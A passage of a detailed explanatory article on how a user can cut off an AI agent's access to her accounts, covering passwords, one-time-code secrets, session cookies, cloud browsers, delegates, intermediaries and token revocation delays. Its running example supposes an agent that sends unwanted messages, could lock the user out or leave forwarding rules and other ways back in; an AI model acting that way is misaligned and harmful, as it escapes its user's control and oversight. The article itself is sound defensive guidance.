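The feature is new and so far limited to some users. Rubery announced it to web developers with Chrome 145 in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. Ackerman and colleagues announced public availability with Chrome 146 in April 2026 and described a macOS version as upcoming. Since May, Google has turned it on by default for its business customers who use Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). It is also available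 for personal Google accounts. Other sites have to add support on their own servers. Google designed it with Microsoft as an open web standard, so other browsers could adopt it.

### An agent that knows the password

If Ruth typed her password into the agent's settings, the agent can log in at any time. The service accepts the password and starts a new session, and it may email Ruth about an unfamiliar device.

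Ruth may also have given the agent the secret behind her one-time codes, perhaps so that it could log in at night without waking her for one. An authenticator app shares this secret with the service when the user sets it up, and both calculate each code from the secret and the current time. Anyone with a copy of the secret can calculate all the future codes.

To lock the agent out, she should proceed in this order:

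1. Stop the agent, or move to a device it has never used. An agent running in her browser might see the new password as she enters it.
2. Change the password.
3. End all other sessions.
4. Remove the authenticator app from the account and set it up again, which creates a new secret.
5. Log in with the new password on her own devices.

If a user ended her sessions before changing her password, the agent could log straight back in. Replacing the secret that generates her login codes matters even after the password change. Otherwise, the codes would not protect her if the agent, or anyone who had copied its settings, got the new password.

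### What a new password leaves in place

Ruth needs the separate step for ending sessions because a password change doesn't always end them. *Session invalidation*, Ping Identity's documentation for a login system that companies install, states that existing sessions continue after a password change unless the company sets up a way to end them. OWASP requires sites to offer to end all other sessions after a user changes a password or other login factor. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* also allows sites to end them automatically after a reset.

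The large consumer services differ in whether they sign out other devices. Notebookcheck's *The phone you sold is still signed in to your accounts* compared their help pages in September 2026. Amazon signs the user out of its apps and websites on every device except Kindles. Netflix offers a checkbox for signing out all devices and recommends leaving it checked. Microsoft's, Apple's and Instagram's help pages don't explain what happens to signed-in devices.

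Google signs the user out everywhere except on devices she uses to confirm her identity, some devices with third-party apps that have access to her account, and home devices, such as smart speakers, that she has given access.

Google treats the grants of connected apps differently from sessions. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password revokes the access and refresh tokens of apps that can read the user's mail. Apps with access only to her calendar, contacts, photos or Drive files stay connected, as Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps* points out. Even some mail access survives:

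- Programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services, keep their access.
- App passwords, which Google issues for programs that can't use its normal login, still work.
- A mail program that is already connected can continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

Microsoft documents its work accounts in more detail. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* distinguishes between logins made with a password and logins made some other way. It also lists separately the tokens held by confidential clients, such as an agent that runs on its developer's server. The main results are as follows:

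| Action | Password logins | Other logins | Confidential clients' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes her password | Cookies and tokens end | Cookies and tokens survive | Survive |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Cookies and tokens end | Cookies survive, tokens end | End |
| The user signs out through single sign-out | Cookies end, tokens survive | Cookies end, tokens survive | Survive |
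| The user or an administrator revokes all her refresh tokens | Cookies and tokens end | Cookies and tokens end | End |

The effect of a password reset also depends on which page the administrator uses. A reset in the Azure portal does no more than Ruth changing the password herself, so a server-based agent with its own tokens would stay connected. Revoking all refresh tokens is the most thorough option, but it also disconnects every other app Ruth has approved. Even this can't directly end a session that an application started with its own cookie.

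For personal accounts, Microsoft offers a "Sign out everywhere" button, which can take up to 24 hours to work and doesn't sign out Xbox consoles. Google has no equivalent button, according to Notebookcheck, so Ruth would have to sign out of her devices one at a time. Google's *Sign out of or remove your account from Gmail* says she must sign out of every session on a device to be sure the device has no access.

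If her employer manages the account, an administrator can reset her sign-in cookies. Google warns that this signs her out of browsers but not out of apps such as Drive for desktop. Revoking third-party apps' access is a separate step.

### A login filled by a password manager

Ruth can avoid most of this trouble if a password manager handles the login. When the agent reaches the shop's login page, it asks the manager to log in. The manager checks the page's address, may ask Ruth to approve, and enters the password directly into the form, so the language model never receives it. The shop treats this as an ordinary login and sets a session cookie in the browser that the agent controls.

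The agent then has a session but no password. To cut it off, Ruth first withdraws its permission to use the manager, then ends the session. If she ended the session first, the agent could use the manager to log in again, and she might not notice if the manager no longer needed her approval each time. She can keep her password, so her phone and tablet stay signed in. If the agent was using its own browser, she doesn't need to log in again anywhere.

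This works only if the password stays hidden after the manager fills it in. A program that can run scripts in the page can usually read a password field. On many sites, an agent could also click "show password" and read the password from a screenshot. If Ruth thinks the agent may have seen the password, she should change it.

The password manager should also not fill in the current password on a password-change page, because the agent could then set a new password and lock the user out without learning the old one.

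### What the agent may have left behind

While logged in as Ruth, the agent could have created new ways into her account. These have their own credentials or need none, so they can keep working after the session ends and even after she changes her password. A forwarding rule, for example, sends copies of her mail to another address without anyone logging in. If those copies include password-reset links, whoever receives them could get into her other accounts.

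Once the agent is out, Ruth should check for these changes:

- Recovery addresses and phone numbers. She should look at these first, because anyone who controls one may be able to reset the new password.
- Passkeys, authenticator apps and trusted devices that she didn't add.
- Forwarding rules, mail filters, and people with permission to read her mailbox.
- App passwords, and API keys on any developer accounts she has.
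- Connected apps. Google lists these on its third-party connections page. Apps connected to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, are on a separate list, according to Notebookcheck.
- Remaining sessions. A short list doesn't prove that she has found them all, since Netflix, for instance, leaves out devices that have been inactive for more than 90 days.

If she made these checks while the agent still had access, it could add something new afterward. Removing an app also doesn't delete the data it has already collected, so she has to ask its developer to delete that.

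Some sites make such changes harder. OWASP requires a full new login before anyone can change an account's email address, phone number, second factor or recovery details. On a site that follows this rule, an agent with Ruth's session cookie can't change them unless it also knows her password and can produce her codes. OWASP's examples don't include forwarding rules or API keys, but its strictest level requires a further check before highly sensitive operations, and a site could apply that check to changes to forwarding rules and API keys.

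The table shows what Ruth has to do in each case before she makes these checks.

| How the agent had access | What the service sees | What to end, in order | Cost to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked in her browser | Her usual browser and session | The extension, then her session at each site | None if she only removes the extension; otherwise one new login per site |
| It used copied cookies | Her session, perhaps from two places | Whatever copied the cookies, then the session on the server | One new login, or one on each device if she ends every session |
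| It stored her password, and perhaps her one-time-code secret | A new login with the right password and code | The password, then all other sessions, then the secret | A password change on every device, or account recovery if the agent changed the password first |
| A password manager filled in the login | A new login with the right password | The agent's permission to use the manager, then its session | None if the agent had its own browser; one new login if it shared hers |

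## Separating the agent on websites that offer no delegated access

Ruth's shop has no OAuth server, so it can't issue the agent an OAuth token. It accepts a password and sets a session cookie. Ruth can still give the agent a credential that nobody else uses, whether a cookie or a token, and later revoke only that credential.

| | Cookie | Token or key |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The agent works in Ruth's browser, and ending the session logs her out too | Five agents use one API key, and revoking it stops all five |
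| Separate | The agent logs in through its own browser, and Ruth's session stays open when its session ends | The agent has its own OAuth grant, and Ruth stays logged in when she removes it |

### A browser of the agent's own

Several companies run browsers for agents on their own servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains how a user logs in to one. When ChatGPT reaches the shop's sign-in page, it pauses and shows Ruth a form. The form sends what she enters directly to the remote browser, and the model can't see the password. The browser keeps the new session's cookie but can't use the cookies or saved passwords on Ruth's laptop.

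Under the test for selective revocation, A now contains one session cookie, which is not in H. Ruth can revoke it and stay logged in everywhere, provided that the agent has no way to log in again. She should work in this order:

1. Stop the agent's current task and cancel any scheduled ones.
2. Remove any password stored for the agent, and its permission to use a password manager.
3. End the agent's session at the shop.
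4. Delete the login data that the agent's maker has saved.

The third step is easy if the shop lists sessions one by one and Ruth can recognize the agent's, but many sites don't offer this. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (Markert, Adhikari and Das, 2023) found that 33% of the 158 sites it examined let users sign out of individual sessions. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* (Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues) checked 100 popular services for notices and logs that help users spot intruders. It found that 29 had none and another 10 showed nothing that would help a user identify a second device.

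Changing the password is a poor substitute for revoking the agent's access. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025) tested password changes on 96 websites, and only 8 logged the user out of all devices. On most of the others, the agent's session would probably stay active after the change.

Ruth may have a simpler option, because OpenAI and Google both let users take control of the remote browser. She can open the shop there and click "Log out", which ends that session on any site that handles logout properly. She doesn't need a session list, so she can't pick the wrong entry. But she has to log out before deleting the browser's cookies. If she logged in to the shop with her Google account, she should sign out of Google in the remote browser too.

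### Where the makers keep the login

Deleting the saved data prevents the agent's maker from loading the login again, but it may not log out a browser that is already running. Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, stores encrypted copies of cookies and local storage (other data that sites keep in the browser) on its servers. It loads them into each new sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. Its "Delete all" button prevents this in new sandboxes, but existing ones may stay logged in.

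AWS, Amazon's cloud division, added a similar feature for developers in February 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles*, 2026). A developer logs in once, saves the browser's data as a profile and uses it to start more sessions. According to AWS's *Using browser profiles*, active sessions keep the data they started with, even if the profile later changes. Deleting a profile may therefore leave every browser started from it logged in. But the website may treat those browsers as one login session because they have copies of the same cookie, in which case ending that session would log them all out.

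CloudCruise's *Clear browser state* describes a command that deletes an agent's saved cookies. The next time the agent runs, it logs in again with the credentials in CloudCruise's vault. In the terms of the test, A still contains the password, so Ruth has to delete the vault entry as well.

H Company, another maker of browser agents, offers both vaults and profiles. Any agent in the customer's organization can load a profile, so several agents can share one login. Ending that login at the website would cut them all off. To remove agents individually, a company needs a separate login for each, even if they all use the same account.

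| Maker | What it saves | How to delete it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cookies and other browser data | In the cloud browser settings, for one site or all | The site may keep the session open on its server |
| Google, for Gemini Agent | Cookies and other browser data | In the remote browser settings, for all sites | The agent loses its logins everywhere |
| Manus | Encrypted cookies and local storage | "Delete all" in the cloud browser | Existing sandboxes may stay logged in |
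| AWS | Cookies and local storage in a profile | The developer deletes the profile | Active sessions keep their data |
| CloudCruise | Browser data, with credentials in a vault | The developer clears the browser data | The agent logs in again from the vault |
| H Company | The whole logged-in state | The customer deletes the profile | Other agents may use the same profile |

### More than one way in

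An agent with its own session may also have other access to the same account. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the agent may act in Gmail through its remote browser even after the user disconnects the Gmail app from Gemini. Both routes belong in A, so Ruth would need to disconnect the app and end the browser's session.

Google's newer Gemini Spark can also switch browsers during a task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Spark can work in Chrome on the user's computer and may continue in a remote browser if she turns the computer off. With her permission, it can also log in with passwords saved in Google's password manager. Ruth might therefore share a session with the agent in the morning, while in the evening it uses a separate one. To cut it off, she would have to end its access to both sessions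 and to her saved passwords.

An agent can have a separate session on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode for the agent in the company's browser. In this mode, the agent doesn't use the user's existing cookies and logs in to an account only with her specific approval.

Even with its own session, the agent generally has all of Ruth's rights at the shop, and the shop may still be unable to tell its actions from hers. She can remove the agent easily but can't limit what it does before then. She also has to trust the company that stores the cookies, as Logto's *How Manus handles login state and user credentials in the Cloud Browser* points out. If thieves copy the cookies from the company's servers, deleting the originals won't stop them, so Ruth must end the sessions at the websites. Some sites also block cloud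 browsers. OpenAI leaves that decision to them and suggests trying another site or opening the page in one's own browser.

### An account or a staff seat for the agent

Ruth could also open a second shop account for the agent, with its own password and a payment card with a low limit. She could then cut the agent off without affecting her own account, either by closing the agent's account or by changing its password and ending its sessions. The two accounts share no credentials, so this arrangement passes the test as long as the agent can't get into hers some other way.

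Changing the password on the agent's shop account won't keep the agent out if it can read the account's email. WorkOS's *Logging AI agents into web apps* (2026) mentions services that give agents their own inboxes, where they can collect verification codes. If the shop account uses such an inbox, the agent can request a password reset and open the emailed link. Ruth should cut off the agent's access to the inbox before changing the password, or register the account with an email address the agent can't access.

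A second account has other drawbacks. It lacks Ruth's order history and loyalty points, and the shop's terms may allow only one account per person or forbid automated use. If the shop finds out that the agent's account belongs to Ruth, it might suspend both accounts, and she would lose her own access.

At work, the equivalent is a staff seat, a separate user account in the company's software. An administrator gives the agent a seat, chooses what it may do and suspends the seat if something goes wrong. The company may have to pay for another licence. Suspending the seat also has to end the agent's open sessions, or the agent may stay logged in until they time out. Suspending a seat is usually safer than deleting it, because colleagues may still need the files the agent created.

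The agent's role matters as much as its separate login. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a limited role can read or change data beyond its intended permissions. If the administrator makes the agent an administrator too, it could create another account before she suspends the first.

### Letting the agent in as a delegate

The agent needs to work in Ruth's mailbox, so a second account is of little use on its own. Some mail services let a mailbox's owner give another account access to it, a feature intended for assistants and colleagues. Ruth could create an account for the agent and add it as a delegate. The agent would then log in with its own password, and she could revoke its access by removing it as a delegate, without logging in again or changing a password.

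*The Influence of Architectural Styles on Security* gives an unusually detailed list of what a delegated-access feature needs. The 2014 study concerns a certification authority, an organization that issues digital certificates, and calls the delegate an "account sitter". The account's owner adds the sitter by email address and confirms the change through a link sent to her own address. She can see the names and addresses of everyone with access, and can revoke anyone's access. The sitter can choose the properties of a new certificate, but only the owner can submit the public key that goes into it, so the sitter can't obtain a certificate for his own key.

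A mail service could divide the work similarly by letting the delegate write drafts that only the owner can send. Ruth's agent could then have kept answering invitations, and she would have seen the strange messages before anyone else did. Without this restriction, the agent can send any message until she removes it as a delegate.

The service has to check the delegate's permission on every request, or at least end the delegate's access to the mailbox when the owner removes them. If it checks only when the delegate opens the mailbox, an agent that already has the mailbox open could keep using it after being removed. The arrangement may also require a paid licence, and the service's terms may require delegates to be people.

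If members of a shared mailbox each log in with a separate account, an administrator can remove the agent without affecting anyone else. If they all use the same password, removing the agent means changing that password for the whole team.

### An intermediary that makes the requests

An intermediary can hold Ruth's credentials and use them for the agent. The agent sends requests without those credentials, and the intermediary decides whether to allow each one, adds the needed credentials, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. To cut the agent off, Ruth tells the intermediary to refuse the agent's requests. She keeps her password and sessions because A contains only what identifies the agent to the intermediary. The service doesn't have to support anything new.

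An intermediary for websites has to keep the site's cookies and return only the page to the agent. If the agent received the cookies, it could stay logged in after Ruth revoked its access, as it can after a password manager fills in a login.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an intermediary built for healthcare, which runs beside each agent and holds its keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the intermediary but can't steal the keys. The intermediary also limits where requests can go and how many the agent can make, which would have slowed Ruth's agent. The vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds a credential only to requests for the service it belongs to, so an agent can't make the vault send the credential to an attacker's server. *CapSeal* (2026) applies the idea to SSH, a common way of controlling remote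 computers, and allows only certain machines and command patterns.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, designed an intermediary that also works out which permissions the agent needs:

1. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope finds the narrowest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones.
3. It gives the agent a session token, which the agent attaches to each call.
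4. It checks each call against the user's permissions and rejects those that fall outside them.
5. It sends permitted calls to the service with the user's real credentials.

The second step is an optimization problem. For each permission v, x_v is 1 if MiniScope selects the permission and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimizes the sum of cost(v) · x_v while ensuring that at least one selected permission covers each planned call. The value of cost(v) is higher for permissions that allow more kinds of call. The calculation is necessary because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can run under more than one permission.

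MiniScope lets the user allow a permission once, for the current session, or always. It discards session permissions when the session ends, and she can revoke a permanent one by editing its entry. Each session works from its own copy of her permissions, so the change may not reach sessions that are already open, and she should end those too.

MiniScope would not have stopped the strange messages, because Ruth had allowed the agent to send mail and, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, MiniScope can't prevent misuse within the permissions the user has granted. It also derives its permissions from OAuth scopes, and its ten test applications included Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For a shop without OAuth, someone would have to define the permissions by hand and write software to carry out each action on the website.

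*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter design, in which the user approves individual operations. The agent requests an operation, such as sending a particular message, and the user reviews it and signs an approval with a passkey or similar device. A custodian, the program that holds the secret, checks that the approval is recent and matches the operation, then carries out the operation and returns only the result. Each approval covers only that operation, so Ruth can cut the agent off by refusing its next request.

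This would have stopped the messages if Ruth had read them before approving. But with dozens of replies a day, she might start approving them without reading them. MiniScope requests confirmation less often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it did so 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the user's habits.

With any of these designs, someone who breaks into the intermediary may get the credentials for every account it serves. Ruth would then have to revoke all of them at the services and change each stored password on all her devices, although the arrangement normally requires no such work. Yu and colleagues reduce the risk by encrypting the stored secrets so that a copy of the custodian's storage is not enough to recover them. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory during an operation could still obtain a secret, unless the custodian runs on specially protected hardware.

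The service may also attribute the agent's requests to Ruth, since they carry her credentials. Using an intermediary therefore isn't enough to satisfy terms like Amazon's, which require agents to identify themselves.

### Access that the agent can't renew

Ruth could also give the agent access that ends automatically. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes a product in which the agent asks to use certain tools, a person approves, and access ends when the session expires. The agent can't renew it. The product relies on existing OAuth connections, so it wouldn't work with Ruth's shop. But an intermediary that stores the password could apply the same limit by refusing the agent's requests after two hours.

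A cloud browser offers a rougher form of separation. If Ruth typed in the password and security code herself, the agent can't log in again after the shop's session ends. The shop decides how long the session lasts, and WorkOS notes that some cookies last for hours and others for weeks. Ruth can end the session sooner by logging the agent out after each errand. Google similarly suggests deleting the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

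Ruth has to approve each session or log in again, which rules out most work that the agent does overnight. A time limit is also no substitute for revocation. Unless Ruth can end a session early, the arrangement fails the test until the time runs out. If the agent has two hours of access and starts sending strange messages after ten minutes, it can continue for another 110.

Some work may continue even then. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a queued message can outlast the approval under which the agent prepared it.

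## How long a revoked credential keeps working

When Ruth removes the agent's access on her account page, the page may confirm the change immediately while the agent keeps sending messages. The exposure window is the time between the command to revoke a credential and the moment every service refuses it. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) recommends that companies measure this window, because a successful revocation command doesn't prove that access has ended. An analyst can start by comparing the time of the command with the time of the last request that succeeded.

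### Reference tokens and self-contained tokens

The length of the window depends mostly on how the service checks a token. A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so a mail server that receives one has to ask the authorization server about it. The standard way to ask is token introspection:

1. The agent sends the mail server a request with its access token.
2. The mail server forwards the token to the authorization server's introspection address.
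3. The authorization server looks the token up and replies whether it is active and what it allows.
4. The mail server carries out the request or refuses it.

If Ruth has revoked the token, the authorization server replies that it is inactive, and the agent's next request fails.

A self-contained token includes its permissions, its expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. The mail server verifies the signature, reads the rest and decides whether to allow the request without contacting another server. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains, a revocation call under RFC 7009 notifies only the authorization server, which the mail server never contacts. The agent can therefore use the token until it expires. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* treats such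 tokens as impossible to revoke in practice and recommends a default lifetime of one hour.

Microsoft's Entra ID issues self-contained tokens. According to Insinuator, it supports neither introspection nor the standard revocation call, and Microsoft considers an extra request for every API call too much overhead. If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token already in use can keep working for up to 90 minutes unless the service receives one of the signals described below.

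### Caches and slow propagation

A service that looks up every credential can still accept one after it has been revoked. Large providers store their records on many servers, and a deletion reaches some of them sooner than others.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes testing how long deleted keys still work for the security company Aikido. In each trial, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Some servers refused the key within seconds, while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. Keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, and the shortest time was just under 8 minutes, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for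 23 minutes, research shows*. One refused request therefore doesn't prove that a key has stopped working, since the next may reach a server that still accepts it.

Google at first declined to fix this, but in May 2026 it reopened the report and began treating it as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now. The trials covered only API keys, and the OAuth tokens that Ruth's agent holds may behave differently. In *How long does it take to invalidate a revoked token*, a thread on Google Cloud's user forum, a developer reports that revoked OAuth tokens kept working for up to about seven seconds. According to the reply, the delay comes from the time the database takes to copy the change.

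Some delay is deliberate. To avoid checking the same token repeatedly, a mail server may cache (temporarily store) the authorization server's response for 30 seconds. If Ruth revokes the token just after the mail server receives that response, the agent can keep using it for nearly 30 seconds.

### Counting what the agent can still do

Let L be the time left before a self-contained token expires, and P the time a revocation takes to reach the service. The exposure window W is then at most the smaller of the two:

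W ≤ min(L, P)

If revocations never reach the service, P is infinite and the window lasts until the token expires. An agent that takes r actions a minute can take at most r × min(L, P) actions during the window.

Suppose Ruth's agent takes 20 actions a minute. She revokes its access when its token has 37 minutes left, but the mail server doesn't check for revocations, so the agent can take 37 × 20 = 740 more actions. With a five-minute token, it could take at most 100. If the server checked for revocations and cached each result for 30 seconds, the agent could take at most 10.

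The table compares these arrangements for a full hour of work at the same speed. It assumes that revocations reach the authorization server's own records immediately.

| Arrangement | Longest window | Most actions in the window | Calls to the authorization server per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no check | 60 minutes | 1,200 | 1 |
| Five-minute token, no check | 5 minutes | 100 | 12 |
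| Check cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 | 120 |
| Check at every use | Almost none | Only a request already in progress | 1,200 |

These are upper limits. If Ruth revokes the agent's access at a random point in a token's life, half of that life will remain on average, so a one-hour token would allow about 600 more actions on average.

The calculation also assumes that she has ended the agent's refresh token. It leaves out any tokens the agent has already obtained by exchanging another token, which *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out may keep working after the original is revoked. Each service also has its own window, so the calendar may accept the agent's calendar token long after the mail server has started rejecting its mail token.

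In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) uses the same product of speed and token lifetime to argue that revocation delays designed around people are too long for software. In one minute, a person making one request a second could make 60, while an automated system making 10,000 a second could make 600,000. An assistant that reads and writes mail for one person works at a rate much closer to the person's. But 740 unwanted messages are still a lot, so Ruth should also stop the agent's process if she can, rather than wait for the token to expire.

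### Shorter lifetimes and more frequent checks

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. The agent has to keep renewing its token, and after a revocation the authorization server refuses the next renewal. The user wouldn't notice the renewals unless one failed. But if the authorization server broke down for ten minutes, every agent that depended on it would lose access.

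Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and gave them up. Its *Continuous access evaluation* reports that they made services less pleasant to use and less reliable "without eliminating risks". The company doesn't publish the lifetimes it tried or the failures it saw, so this is weak evidence against five-minute tokens for an agent that works in the background.

Checking a credential at every use means it stops working almost as soon as it is revoked, but each request has to wait for another server. Caching the answers reduces the load but can let a revoked credential work for longer, and the service's operator can choose how much delay to accept. The service could make a fresh check before sending or deleting mail and use a cached answer when the agent only reads.

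With a revocation list, services regularly download the identifiers of revoked tokens and refuse any token on the list. If the mail server downloads it every five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for about five minutes plus the time the authorization server takes to publish a change. The list can leave out expired tokens, so it stays short when tokens are short-lived. According to Insinuator, an earlier proposal for such a list in OAuth expired without becoming a standard.

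All these methods can work on a single token, so a service can use any of them to cut off the agent without affecting Ruth's own session.

### Signals sent to the services

An authorization server can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to check. According to API Evangelist, the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices, became final in September 2025 along with two sets of event definitions, one for changes to sessions and devices and the other for compromised accounts. A related specification, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a login provider send commands to an application, such as one to end a user's sessions.

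Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation. Microsoft describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's access:

1. An application that can handle early refusals gets an access token from Entra.
2. The administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
3. Entra sends a revocation event to the service, such as Exchange, Microsoft's mail server.
4. The application presents its token. The service finds the event and refuses the token, although it hasn't expired.
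5. The application returns to Entra, which asks the user to log in again.

Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Insinuator measured shorter delays by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. It took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so its figures show only the general pattern.

| Provider and credential | Delay | Basis |
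|---|---|---|
| Google, deleted API keys | Just under 8 to nearly 23 minutes | Ten trials by Aikido |
| Microsoft, services that receive signals | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft's own warning |
| SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | Insinuator's measurements |
| Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | Insinuator's measurements |
| Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to Microsoft's services | A few seconds to several minutes | Insinuator's measurements |
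| Microsoft, tokens without signals | Up to 90 minutes | The token's lifetime |

At 20 actions a minute, a five-minute delay at Exchange would allow 100 more actions, the same as an unchecked five-minute token.

These signals are fast, but they don't help much with cutting off one agent. The events that Microsoft lists all concern the user as a whole:

- An administrator deletes or disables her account.
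- Someone changes or resets her password.
- Someone turns on multifactor authentication for her.
- An administrator revokes all her refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's software judges her account to be at high risk.

Removing one application's access isn't on the list, so if Ruth's employer removed only the agent's grant, the agent's current access token would presumably work until it expired. The administrator could cut off the agent sooner by revoking all of Ruth's refresh tokens, but then Ruth would have to log in again too.

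Ruth might even lose her session while the agent keeps its access. Insinuator found that an application doesn't receive a token that responds to these signals unless it requests one, and Microsoft's own applications often don't. If the agent's developer hadn't requested one either, revoking everything could interrupt Ruth within minutes but leave the agent with a working token for up to 90 minutes. Disabling her account might stop both, since an earlier test that Insinuator describes found that services sometimes refused ordinary tokens after an account was disabled.

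But disabling the account to stop an agent can keep the user locked out even after an administrator enables it again, because the services also take time to register that change. Microsoft gives a typical delay of 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. Ruth could be locked out of her mail for more than half an hour after the administrator enables her account.

An agent that has its own identity may lose access sooner. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes a feature that responds to signals about service principals, the entries that represent applications in Microsoft's directory. When an administrator disables or deletes a service principal, the application can lose access to Microsoft Graph within minutes, without any change to a person's account. The application must have requested the right kind of token, and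 the feature has licensing limits. It applies to tokens issued to the application itself, so it probably wouldn't help with an agent that holds a token for Ruth's account.

A revocation signal can apply to a single token instead of a whole user. When people link an account at another company to Google, Google asks that company to notify it if the company revokes a token for the link. That notice goes to Google, which holds the token, and mainly keeps the two companies' records consistent. But a similar notice sent to a mail server could make it refuse only one agent's token.

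### When tokens last longer because signals exist

The other difficulty is that few services support continuous access evaluation. Insinuator could inspect the tokens for 740 Microsoft services, and only 33 of those services (about 4.5%) supported it. Outside companies have no public interface for adding it to their own services.

Where signals are available, Microsoft allows access tokens to last up to 28 hours, on the grounds that revocation no longer depends on expiry. Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long-lived token an administrator can revoke at any moment is safer than a short-lived one that nobody can revoke early. In *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), Office 365 for IT Pros is less sure that longer lifetimes are a good thing. Insinuator objects that some events never produce a signal, in which case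 a stolen token could work for the full 28 hours.

As a rough calculation, suppose a signal ends access in five minutes when it works, and a 28-hour token lasts its full 1,680 minutes when it doesn't. If a fraction p of signals fail, access continues for an average of 5(1 − p) + 1,680p minutes. This exceeds the 60 minutes of an ordinary token once p is above about 3.3%, or one revocation in thirty. Graslie's argument therefore holds for disabled accounts, because Microsoft sends a signal for those and it was reliable in the tests, but it fails for Ruth if removing a single agent sends no signal. In that case, an agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 33,600 more with a fresh 28-hour token.

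Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's tests issued long-lived tokens. Administrators can bring their lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

### Credentials with a limited number of uses

A token can also expire after a set number of actions. South recommends this for fast agents because it limits the damage even if revocation is late. Parakhin gives the reasoning in a short proof. If a credential allows n operations and the agent has used k of them when its user revokes access, the agent can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works. It then has to ask the authorization server for a new credential, and the server refuses.

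If Ruth's agent had tokens good for ten uses each, it could take at most ten more actions with its current token after revocation. At 20 actions a minute, it would need a new token every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. A check cached for 30 seconds would also run 120 times an hour and allow at most ten more actions at that speed. If the agent sped up to 200 actions a minute, the cached check would allow up to 100 actions, while the token would still allow only ten.

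Parakhin compared several revocation methods in a simulation of an agent performing 100 operations per unit of time. A token lasting 60 units allowed 6,000 operations after revocation, a revocation notice that took five units to arrive allowed 500, and a limit of 50 uses allowed 50. The results were identical in all ten runs. Because they follow directly from the model's assumptions, they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how real services would perform.

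Limiting how many times a credential can be used requires counting the uses. If several servers accept the same self-contained token, each handles only some of the agent's requests, so they need a shared count or a single intermediary that handles every request. The limit also applies separately to each credential, so an agent with five credentials could use all five up to their limits. Some actions are also more harmful than others. Ten requests might add ten calendar entries or delete ten folders of mail. A service could allow 50 uses for reading and one for deleting, but the risky operations would then require more frequent renewals.

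### NIST's guidance on tokens

On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, published jointly with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that they cover token lifetimes, revocation and session management, mainly for digitally signed tokens. The guidelines are for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but a co-author told Pogorelec that commercial companies could use them too.

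In December 2025, NIST published a draft for comment, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). It recommended that access tokens last no more than an hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources. Providers could adjust the lifetime if they had other protections, such as revocation or a way to tie tokens to one device. The draft also suggested single-use or very short-lived access tokens for high-risk applications.

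Galluzzo and Regenscheid accepted that providers can't always revoke self-contained tokens everywhere at once. They described revoking all of one user's access tokens as extremely complicated and perhaps technically impossible, and recommended short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens to limit the damage. They also pointed providers to two drafts for faster revocation, Parecki's proposal and the Token Status List, which lets services look up whether a token is still valid.

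The draft required providers that suspect a compromised login to be able to end sessions and refuse the related tokens until the user logs in again. It also required revocations to reach every connected system, but the passage set no deadline.

Providers had to tell their customers how far revocation reaches and which methods they use. Requiring them to also disclose the longest delay before revocation takes effect would be more useful to someone choosing an agent, because she could work out how many actions it might take after she cut it off.

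### The same delay in web sessions

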